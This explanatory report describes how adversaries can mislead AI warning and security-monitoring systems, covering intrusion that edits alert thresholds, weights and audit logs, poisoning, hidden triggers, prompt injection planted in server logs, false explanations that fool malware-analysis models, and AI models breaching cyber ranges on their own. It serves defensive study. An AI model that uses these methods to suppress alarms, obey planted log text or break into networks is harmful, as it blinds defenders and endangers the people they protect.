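# How adversaries can mislead AI warning systems: cyberattacks, false data and physical deception

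## What an AI warning system does and how it can be misled

An AI warning system uses machine learning to detect or forecast threats and alert people to them. Some monitor computer networks for intruders, some search satellite images for troops and ships, and others scan news and official reports for signs of a coming war. Governments want these systems largely because their agencies collect far more data than analysts can examine. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US satellite-imagery agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called warning "the big behemoth for us" in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). His agency was trying to extend its software from recognising known objects to spotting departures from the usual pattern.

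An AI warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm warns of a threat that does not exist, and a missed warning is a failure to raise an alarm about a real one. Both happen without any adversary's help, but an adversary who interferes gains some choice over which error occurs and when. A state preparing a surprise attack wants a missed warning. False alarms can provoke a response or send forces to the wrong place, and enough of them will wear out the people who have to answer them.

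### One warning, from sensor to decision

In a hypothetical case, an army moves two hundred vehicles by night to a railhead near a border, and the neighbouring state's warning system should detect the movement.

An AI warning system first collects data. Satellites photograph a railhead, receivers pick up radio traffic, and software gathers local news and social media posts. An adversary can mislead the system at this stage without access to its computers, by hiding the real vehicles, setting out dummies a hundred kilometres away, or publishing stories about a routine exercise.

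Models then turn this material into something an analyst can use. NDU Press (2026) illustrates the two phases of a model's life with a threat detector for computer networks. In training, developers build the model from records of how users behave. In inference, the finished model scores, in real time, how likely a user is to be an insider threat. In the railhead case, an image model might count vehicles and compare the count with an ordinary week. A language model might read the news, usually after a search step called retrieval, in which the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model. An adversary could have corrupted the training data years earlier, or could get a planted article into today's search results or break in and alter the model.

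Suppose the result is a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and operators have set the alert threshold at 0.8, so that any higher score raises an alarm. An intruder who can edit the threshold can suppress the alarm without touching the model. An outsider can achieve a similar effect more slowly by giving the operators a reason to raise the threshold themselves.

The alarm now reaches an analyst, who should compare it with other sources before passing it on, but the amount of checking varies widely. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, the US National Security Agency automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepted communications, and some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Detection can also be closely linked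 to military action. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detections, generative AI, planning and target management among the functions of a single US military system. An adversary who controls the analyst's display can change what the analyst believes, but may not need to, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). For example, Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, recounts that in spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel after a chatbot misidentified materials on board.

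The commander or minister who makes the final decision has usually seen only a summary, which makes it hard to spot anything that went wrong earlier.

### Three routes in

These openings fall into three groups, according to what the adversary has to get hold of.

A direct attack targets the warning system's own computers, model, settings or displayed output. The adversary needs access, which is hard to get if the system is well guarded, but with access they can control the system and delete its alarms. An indirect attack plants false material in sources the system reads, without access to the system. This can be as easy as publishing a web page, though the attacker often cannot tell whether the system has collected the page. Physical deception arranges objects, surfaces, movements or signals so that sensors give false readings.

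Physical deception, such as a rubber decoy tank, can mislead a warning system even when the camera works, the data link is secure and the photograph is authentic. Provenance checks use verifiable information about where a piece of data came from and who has changed it. They can expose a doctored image, but they will pass a genuine photograph of a decoy.

Security researchers often divide the subject differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. That boundary is sensible for research, but the owner of a warning system has to worry about both kinds of attack, since an edited threshold and a fooled image model can produce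 the same missed warning.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model is trained on or retrieves, so that its output changes. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for corrupting training data, and treat tampering with text that a finished model reads as a separate class. Their distinction by stage matters here because the two kinds of corruption behave very differently.

Corrupted training data changes a model's parameters, so taking the bad documents off the web does not repair a model that has already learned from them. Developers train large general-purpose models on text from a wide range of public sources, where outsiders can plant material, and many organisations then build on the same model. Timing is difficult for the attacker, who has to plant the material before training, perhaps years before the crisis it is meant to influence. The material also has to survive whatever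 filtering the developer does.

An attacker can mislead a finished model without changing it by planting text in the sources it reads. The attacker can write this text on the morning of a crisis and tailor it to the question analysts will be asking. The text works only if the system retrieves it, and it stops being a threat once someone removes it from the sources. It may contain false facts, such as an invented border clash, or an instruction that the model treats as a command, which is called prompt injection. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, they receive instructions and data through the same channel.

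To use a hidden trigger, an attacker has to plant a response to a particular phrase or pattern during training, then get that phrase or pattern into the live input.

An attacker usually cannot rehearse against a classified system. But if the system is built on a commercial or downloadable foundation model, an attacker who knows or guesses which one can practise on a copy, because a foundation model's weaknesses can carry over into the applications that developers build on it.

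### What AI can and cannot yet foresee

Misleading a warning system matters mainly because people rely on its output, and how far they should rely on it has changed quickly. The most detailed public assessment is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. Based on interviews with officials, academics and companies in both countries, the study concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints.

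AI warning systems are a set of narrow tools, each with its own time window. Risk models score a country's political instability, sometimes as much as two years ahead, though an analyst may learn little from a score showing that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Other models forecast the uncertain outcome of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months ahead. The most precise models predict where events will occur, typically no more than a week ahead and in a closely watched area such as Ukraine or the Taiwan Strait.

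Balakrishnan and colleagues traced the limits to two causes. Wars and coups are rare and records of them are patchy, so models have little to learn from. Many crises also depend on the decision of one person, who may be impulsive or lying. They therefore recommended running several different models and treating the outputs as data points for an analyst to compare, rather than as finished intelligence. They also called detecting "intentionally hidden, poisoned, or corrupted data" a critical technical challenge.

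That verdict dates from April 2025, and part of it is now out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The human side of that comparison dates from 2024, an objection that Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presses hard. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time.)

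Contests against current human forecasters support the same conclusion, however. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Humans still took the top four places in the individual ranking. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

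AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on well-posed questions, which have a date and a rule for settling them. This falls short of reliable strategic warning, since even the best people do not reliably foresee flashpoints. Forecasters in a contest are also given the question, whereas a warning service has to notice that there is something to ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open question how far the success extends to less traditional questions, such as what would follow *if* some other event happened. These contests also do not measure what happens when someone plants false evidence for the forecaster to find. The top system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, generates search queries and retrieves up-to-date material before it forecasts, and an indirect attack targets this step.

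The advice to treat AI as one input among several has held up better. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) used 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and added forecasts from four language models working without retrieval. After calibration, the best model's average squared error was about 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the sources still cut the existing forecasts' error by 3.35%, because the models made different mistakes. The benefit roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast first, which is a reason to keep sources from copying one another. Adding more forecasters does not help by itself, though. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

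### Base rates, and what a flood of false alarms does

The rarity of attacks also limits how far anyone should believe an alarm. The base rate is how often the threat occurs among all the situations a system examines. Suppose a system examines 10,000 situations, of which 10 are real threats. It catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That sounds like a good system. It raises 9 true alarms, and 1% of the other 9,990 situations gives about 100 false ones. Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the two error rates, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

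P(threat | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

An alarm is informative because it raises the probability of a real threat from 0.1% to about 8%. But an analyst who investigates every alarm will still find nothing about 11 times out of 12.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether models could predict when conflict deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day window. Across Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, this happened in 5 of 120 cases, so a rule of always warning was right 4.2% of the time. GPT-4o, by now an old model, received only the country and the dates. It never warned, so it was right in 115 cases but missed every escalation, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model using eleven features of recent violence caught all five but also raised 17 false alarms. When threats are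 this rare, overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of a warning system.

If an attacker causes 100 more false alarms in the first example, there are still 9 true alarms but about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are right. The same attack would lower that share more in a better system. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless situations, 47% of its alarms would be right without the planted alarms and about 8% with them.

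Checking an alarm against a second source helps if the two sources make their mistakes independently. Before the attack, a second system with the same error rates, checking only the first one's alarms, would confirm about 8 of the 9 true alarms and only 1 of the 100 false ones, so an alarm confirmed by both would be right almost 90% of the time. An adversary who plants the same false information in both sources removes this benefit.

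Operators flooded with alarms have a simpler remedy: raising the threshold. The table shows the average effect in the example, assuming that the scores of harmless situations and of real threats follow bell curves of the same width, and that the attacker's plants score like real threats. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs about 111 plants to produce 100 alarms.

| | Real threats caught, of 10 | Ordinary false alarms | Planted false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
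| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 9 | 100 | 0 | 8% |
| Attack, same threshold | 9 | 100 | 100 | 4% |
| Attack, threshold raised until total alarms return to 109 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 84 | 7% |
| Attack, threshold raised further | 5 | 1.5 | 56 | 8% |

If operators raise the alarm threshold just enough to return to their old workload, they miss 2.5 threats in 10, up from 1 in 10 before the attack. If they keep raising it until an alarm is about as likely to be real as it was before, they miss half. The attacker causes these misses by adding false alarms, without hiding any real threats. Crude fake signals that score barely above the old threshold do much less damage, because a small increase filters them out while losing few real threats.

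## Breaking into the monitoring system

A direct attack usually starts with an ordinary break-in, in which an intruder steals a password or exploits a software flaw to reach the warning system's network. The main things the intruder can then change are the incoming sensor values, the alert threshold, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the result on the analyst's screen, and the audit record, which logs what the system did and who altered it.

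| What the intruder changes | Resulting error | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming sensor values | Missed warning if normal readings replace abnormal ones; false alarm if the reverse | A reading taken at the sensor itself, a second sensor, or a contradiction between readings |
| Alert threshold | Missed warning if raised; false alarms if lowered | Comparison with the approved setting, or a sudden change in the number of alarms |
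| Model weights | Either, and possibly only in cases the intruder has chosen | Comparison with a trusted copy of the model, or test cases that happen to cover the altered behaviour |
| Displayed result | Either | Comparison of the screen with the score in storage |
| Audit record | Neither by itself, but it hides the other changes | A second copy on a machine the intruder cannot reach |

Changing the threshold takes the least skill. In the railhead example, raising it from 0.8 to 0.85 would be enough. Anyone who compares the current setting with the approved one will notice the change, but the intruder can restore the old value an hour later. After that, only the audit record shows the change, so a careful intruder also edits the record.

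Altering the weights is much more work. The new model has to fail to recognize the intruder's vehicles and still pass the owner's routine tests, so it is probably easier to train a replacement elsewhere and swap the files. The owner can detect the swap at once by comparing the file with a trusted copy, but will learn very little from this about what the replacement does differently.

False sensor values are the most dangerous of these changes because the model can score them correctly, the threshold can be right, and the audit record can log them accurately. Inspecting the software will not reveal the problem, so the owner has to find a contradiction in the data or check the sensor itself.

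People also tend to discover that an alarm is false, because they check the railhead and find it empty. When a warning is missed, nobody has a reason to check, so the intrusion may stay hidden until the attack.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an intruder showing operators false readings, though it predates today's AI warning systems. It sabotaged gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

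One part of the code attacked the equipment that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who analysed the code, found that it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then closed valves to raise the pressure, and replayed the recording in a loop. The operators, and any alarm software that relied on the same readings, therefore received normal values while the pressure rose.

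An AI detector in the same position would have received the same recording. It might still have detected the deception, because real sensors are noisy and their readings are very unlikely to repeat exactly every 21 seconds. But a program without AI could also find the repetition by comparing each stretch of data with the one before, and a more careful attacker would avoid repetition by generating fresh noise.

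Another part of the code changed the speed of the rotors, at one point slowing them almost to a stop. The malware could not hide the change in sound, and Langner remarked that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection.

### The Idaho experiments

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, has studied the use of machine learning to monitor nuclear facilities. In *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (2020), Sample and Eggers listed ways these models can fail or be attacked. A corrupted model might miss cracks in concrete or lower the priority of a maintenance job. A model that ranks incidents for a response team might learn to put spills above unauthorised entry, and an intruder could then create a spill as a diversion.

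Researchers had demonstrated all of these attacks in academic settings, but not all were viable in a working plant. Sample and Eggers rated none of them as more serious than standard cybersecurity risks.

The laboratory then had people try. For *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (2022), Spirito, Gomez and colleagues gave six scenarios to teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University, made up mostly of undergraduates. The scenarios were:

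- poisoning machine-learning functions that run on a programmable chip;
- planting a hidden trigger in a classifier, to exploit "the excitability of Nuclear Engineers";
- compromising the environment in which developers train models, to keep a way back in;
- getting past an access-control system with crafted inputs;
- an insider working out how a model behaves by querying it;
- repurposing the video surveillance that guards access to nuclear material.

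Several of these need access to the plant's computers or to its developers' machines, so they are direct attacks in the sense used here.

The Georgia Tech team built a simulated reactor and a chain of models to monitor it. The first, a neural network, checked the whole plant for anything outside normal limits. If it found something, a classifier checked for a "transient", a departure from steady operation such as a failing pump or a ruptured steam line. A forecasting model then estimated where the readings were heading, and a final model recommended raising the temperature, lowering it or carrying on. The design called for a shutdown when nothing else would work. The final model chose correctly about 99% of the time in testing. That accuracy doesn't protect against false readings, because a model that responds correctly to a false temperature still recommends the wrong action. An intruder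 who stops the first network from detecting a problem also stops the later models from running.

Even without an attacker, the choice of detector mattered. The team trained two classifiers to spot transients in a steam generator. The first, a linear model, caught every transient but wrongly flagged 8.67% of steady readings. The second, which compared each reading with the most similar past ones, wrongly flagged only 0.42% of steady readings but missed 4.39% of transients. If one reading in a thousand is a transient, the linear model raises about 87 false alarms for each real one, and the second model about 4. An operator who has dismissed 87 alarms will probably dismiss the next, and an intruder could take advantage of that without altering anything.

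Both university teams succeeded in subverting a model. In one test, a 1% change was enough to make a model misclassify a reading as normal operation and miss a warning. Few people would notice a change that small on a dial. In the experiments with hidden triggers, some triggers made a model classify marked data as a transient, and others made it classify the data as steady operation. The Idaho State students also used automatic model-building software to copy models from their outputs. Some copies closely matched the original, which would let an intruder practice on the copy and attack the real system only once.

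In the crudest attack, the Georgia Tech team flooded the simulator's computer and an industrial controller with network traffic. The controller recognised the flood and displayed "Data Storm Detected" on the operators' screen, communication stopped, and the simulator crashed. After such an attack, operators at least know that they are no longer receiving data. A warning system should therefore raise an alarm whenever a sensor stops reporting.

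Spirito and colleagues also describe false data that arose by accident. While the team was sending data from its first simulator to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the pressure in one steam generator hovered around 6,000,000 in the simulator's units, but the value arriving in Azure was a constant 5,000. The team compared the values at both ends without finding where the 5,000 came from, and later moved to a different simulator. An intruder would probably choose a more plausible false value, but a monitoring model would have accepted either one unless someone had given it the expected range of pressures.

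These results come from small models and simulated plants. One early classifier scored 100%, which the team found suspicious. Spirito, who led the project, conceded that many of the attack stories the students wrote were unlikely to succeed as written. The students also did not have to break into a defended network first. But most of them had no experience of this kind of work, and a state's specialists would do better.

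### How hard the break-in is now

Until recently, that first step needed a skilled team. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models could compromise a well-secured network without human help. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. Its designers followed many of the defensive practices that security agencies recommend and did not plant a weak path for the model to find, as earlier ranges had.

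*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded three times in four would win 12 in a row only about 3% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation.

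Progress has been fast. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a simulated company network that was small and weakly defended, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In 3 of 10 attempts it also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that is more relevant to monitoring a power station.

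Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that three conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards matter for amateurs but much less for a state, which can train its own model or download one and remove the safeguards. On the earlier company range, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match the Zero Energy result by mid-2027. The gap may well not hold, however. The AI Security Institute cautioned earlier in 2026 that its measured gap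 did not predict whether open models would reproduce the most recent jumps.

The absence of defenders is the more serious limitation. Fifteen hours of trial and error by a model should produce plenty of suspicious activity for a security team to notice. The institute's earlier ranges did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so they had no reason to avoid detection. Retrying is also harder against a guarded network, where the first failed attempt may alert the owner and ruin the second. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for similar reasons. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had left half finished. An owner who cleans up an intrusion incompletely may therefore leave a way in for someone else's agent.

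It is hard to judge how much the extra starting access helped, since attackers can often get in easily anyway. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

These models still cannot crack some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra look for flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones. The feared wave of attacks had also not arrived by early November. Martin (2026) reported then, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, that experts had yet to see exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered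 flaws.

After compromising a network, an intruder who wants to deceive operators still has to find the warning system, understand it and alter its output in a way that they believe. Zero Energy did not test these steps. The Idaho students managed some of them on simulators, with full access and months to work. No public test has combined a break-in with these later steps, but it would be unwise to assume that an attacker could not do both. The owner of a connected warning system should plan as if a capable attacker will get in, and judge each protection by what it does once the attacker is inside.

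### Protections that might survive an intruder

Disconnecting the network from the internet stops attackers who can only work remotely, but it did not stop Stuxnet, which could travel on USB drives. AI monitoring also tends to weaken this isolation, because models need computing power and a steady supply of data. The second Idaho testbed was designed to pass readings from the simulator and an industrial controller through a gateway and a virtual machine to Azure, where the models ran. In a real plant, an attacker could try to get in through any of those links. Sample and Eggers warned in 2020 that AI could bring new vulnerabilities to previously standalone systems.

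A one-way link, hardware that lets data out and nothing in, would protect the reactor in such an arrangement but not the monitoring models at the other end. Isolation also slows software repairs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching that quickly is difficult when a warning system's owner has to carry every update in by hand and test it first.

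Digital signatures let a warning system detect altered models. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the system recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check catches models that have been edited or swapped. It also catches models that someone corrupted during download, an attack Sample and Eggers list. Alert thresholds should be signed too, since they are far easier to edit.

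A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. If an attacker corrupted the training data, the developer will sign the corrupted model in good faith. Keys can also leak. Stuxnet installed drivers with valid signatures made using certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. An intruder who controls the computer that checks signatures can also turn the check off, so a separate machine should repeat it.

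Sensors can sign their readings too. This stops an intruder from altering data on its way to the model and, if each reading includes a time or serial number, from replaying old readings. Signing doesn't help if the sensor is compromised or if it accurately measures a decoy. Many industrial sensors are too old and simple to sign anything.

Adding separate sensors forces an intruder to falsify two streams of data consistently, which is partly why missile-warning crews compare satellite data with radar. But the streams have to stay separate until they reach the person who compares them. If both pass through one server, or the same administrator's password opens both, a single intrusion can corrupt both. Such nominal separation offers very little protection against an AI model that can take over an entire company network for $168. A gauge that someone has to read in person is slower to check,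 but software cannot alter it remotely.

The remaining check uses physics. Water in a steam generator has to go somewhere, so the mass *M* of water inside changes at a rate equal to the feedwater flowing in minus the steam flowing out:

d*M*/d*t* = *W*(in) − *W*(out)

Suppose the instruments show 500 kilograms per second flowing into the generator and 450 flowing out. The generator should then gain 3,000 kilograms of water a minute. If the level gauge shows no change, at least one reading is wrong. An intruder who edits one value breaks this balance and has to edit the others to restore it. This takes knowledge of the plant, and each additional reading in the balance makes it harder.

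The check has to tolerate some instrument error, and an intruder can keep false readings within that tolerance. A tolerance of 1% of the inflow, or 5 kilograms per second, would allow 18 tonnes of water an hour to go unexplained. The 1% change in the Idaho test might well pass. Adding up the discrepancy over several hours would expose a steady bias, but sensors that nobody has tampered with also drift. Sample and Eggers describe work by the University of Pittsburgh and the Idaho laboratory on using AI to detect such drift, and note that a high rate of false alarms often makes anomalies harder to detect.

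Checking readings against the laws of physics also fails to catch a replay. Stuxnet's 21 seconds of recorded readings came from a real plant, so they obeyed those laws. But a recording cannot react to new commands, so if operators reduce power and the readings stay the same, something is wrong. In 2009 the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed that operators add small random variations to their commands and check that the sensors respond to them. An intruder who does not know the variations cannot fake the response. The drawback is that the variations make control of the plant slightly worse all the time, even if no attack ever comes.

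That method needs a process the operator can control, but a satellite's operator cannot control what happens at a foreign railhead. The closest substitute is a surprise drill, in which the system's owner drives some of its own vehicles into view at a random time and checks that the count on the analyst's screen goes up. A drill tests the whole chain from sensor to display and would catch a frozen or replayed feed, but it would miss an intruder who hides only the vehicles at one railhead.

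Text is even harder to check than sensor data. A language model can't test a false login record or an invented report of troop movements against conservation laws, or compare it with a reading from a pressure gauge.

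## Security logs and threat reports written by the attacker

Cyber defence is a special case because the intruder writes part of the evidence. A web server's log consists largely of what visitors sent to it, such as the address they requested, the username they tried, and the name and version of their browser. A visitor can set any of these to almost any text, and the server usually records even the requests it refuses. Anyone who can reach an organisation's public website can therefore put text into its logs without a password or the kind of break-in described in the previous section.

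This matters more now that language models read the logs. Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and most are harmless, so some teams use models to sort them (triage). A model may label a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarise an incident for an analyst, or recommend a response. In each case, the model's input contains both the visitor's text and its operators' instructions.

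If a model treats text that an attacker has placed in a log as an instruction, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes this failure to confusion about authority, because the model acts on text from a source that has no right to direct it. A human analyst who found a log entry containing a request to ignore it would see the request as a sign of an attack, but a model may treat it as a legitimate request from a colleague.

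### Labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text works. They generated artificial logs in the format of two public research datasets and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested four types of attack against four levels of defence on three tasks, for a total of 48 combinations. Each combination used 120 malicious logs with planted text in one field, plus 80 untouched harmless logs to expose any defence that labelled every log malicious.

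The attack types were plain commands to disregard instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the system's own formatting, and commands disguised as encoded data. Disguised commands never worked. Plain commands never got a malicious log labelled harmless, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack type for each task. The last column gives the average over all attack types and tasks.

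| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average of all attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Fields marked, answers restricted to set forms | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

Restricted answers cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but that average includes attack types that a competent attacker would soon abandon. An attacker who used the best type for each task would succeed 68% of the time without defences and 30% against restricted answers. Removing suspicious phrases lowers that attacker's success rate to 26%, which is about the same given a margin of error of 7 to 9 points on the main figures. Restricted answers have the lower average only because they stopped the plain commands,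 which were already weak.

Restricting the model to set answers made one attack more effective. When the fields were marked as untrusted, the model labelled 15% of malicious logs with false claims of authority as harmless. That rose to 33% when it also had to choose from set answers. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim. They suggest that a narrower choice of answers leads the model to label more doubtful cases harmless.

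The model's recommendations were harder to manipulate than its summaries, but each successful manipulation did more direct damage because the model recommended taking no action against a real attack.

Summaries were the most vulnerable because a summary can hide an attack without ever calling it harmless. A label has to commit itself, and someone can later compare it with the log. A summary has no such slot to fill. Suppose a model reports that a web server "handled routine requests, with some errors". Every word might be true, and the analyst would still not learn that one of the errors came from an attempt to steal the customer database. In the worst case, where planted text imitated the system's formatting and there was no defence, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing. The count of explicit "harmless" labels in those summaries was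 zero, so a safety check that looked only for such labels would have missed nearly all the successful attacks. (The zero may reflect a narrow way of counting, since the one successful summary that Pandey and Bhujang print does describe the entry as classified benign.)

An intrusion usually leaves several log entries, and the intruder may have to hide them all. If there are ten, and each independently has a 96% chance of escaping notice, all ten escape about two times in three. At 38%, the rate for summaries with restricted answers, the chance is below one in ten thousand. But real entries are not independent, because wording that misleads a model once will probably mislead it again. The experiment also scored each log separately, whereas in a summary of a whole batch, one planted passage might affect the description of the other logs.

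These figures come from synthetic logs and one small, old model, so they are a poor guide to how often an attack would work today. Such figures go out of date quickly. For example, Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulated analyst based on earlier published results, and it predicted that plain commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labeller, compared with 0% for the real model.

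The logs were probably also too easy. The disguised commands had no effect in any of their 12 combinations, so the model noticed essentially every attack when the planted text didn't work, whereas models do much worse on realistic evidence.

### Newer models and real products

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replayed the records of a four-day attack on a company network, which produced 1,247 alerts, and let language models search the records before deciding what to do. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's networks.) Every existing approach in the comparison missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. This is a baseline error rate when nobody is trying to manipulate the model.

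Models were more likely to dismiss a real attack when their searches returned no records, so an intruder who stops a machine from keeping logs might get an alert dismissed without planting any text. Asking a model to review its decision within the same conversation made its decisions worse on balance. AIDA, a new system that structures the search for evidence and the review of decisions, cut the share of attack alerts missed to 3.1% and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It closed the remaining alerts, roughly 1,000, without a human, and an attacker would try to influence those decisions.

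Recent models resist crude commands well, but a plausible false explanation can still mislead them. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as malware analysts by adding a coherent but false account of a program's purpose to malicious files, without changing what the programs did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three, initially recognised 35 of 50 files as malicious. With the false account added, it called 30 of those 35 harmless, whereas explicit commands changed none of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but even when they kept the right verdict, they rated the files as less severe and expressed less confidence. Lower severity ratings can help an attacker because many teams deal with the most severe alerts first.

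A false account of this kind is not prompt injection in the narrow sense, because the model follows its operator's instructions correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from false evidence. A filter that removes suspicious instructions won't catch the account, since it contains none. Telling Gemini to verify each file's claims helped, but 15 of the 35 malicious files still passed as harmless.

Planted log text has also worked against a commercial product. *The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a test of Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers. Researchers sent a request containing planted text to a mock victim's public service, which logged it. When the mock victim asked the assistant to explain the log entry, the explanation included the researchers' message and a link to a fake page for stealing passwords. The interface hid the planted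 text unless the user expanded the details. In response, Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That prevents the password theft, but it would not by itself stop planted text from changing what a summary leaves out.

Misleading a model can do more harm when the model can act as well as advise. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that manage computer networks will refuse to carry out an operation when the only authorisation for it appears in untrusted text, such as a log or a support ticket. Pandey and Bhujang did not test such agents, but expect them to be more exposed.

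One sensible protection is to make it harder for a model to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific log fields behind any "harmless" verdict, and that it never recommend inaction without evidence that software can check. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that existing models investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. The drawback of a strict rule is that every dismissal it blocks goes back to a human, and organisations buy AI triage mainly to get rid of harmless alerts.

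### False reports in public threat feeds

Security teams also read what others publish about attacks. This information, called cyber threat intelligence, includes the internet addresses that attackers use, the software flaws they exploit and the habits of particular groups. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 192 papers on using language software to extract such details from technical reports, social media and hacker forums. Many of these sources publish anything that anyone submits.

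An attacker can cause a false alarm by reporting a software flaw that doesn't exist. Denying a real flaw can cause a missed warning. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) calls such denials "negative" intelligence. An attacker can also misdescribe a real flaw so that defenders guard against the wrong thing.

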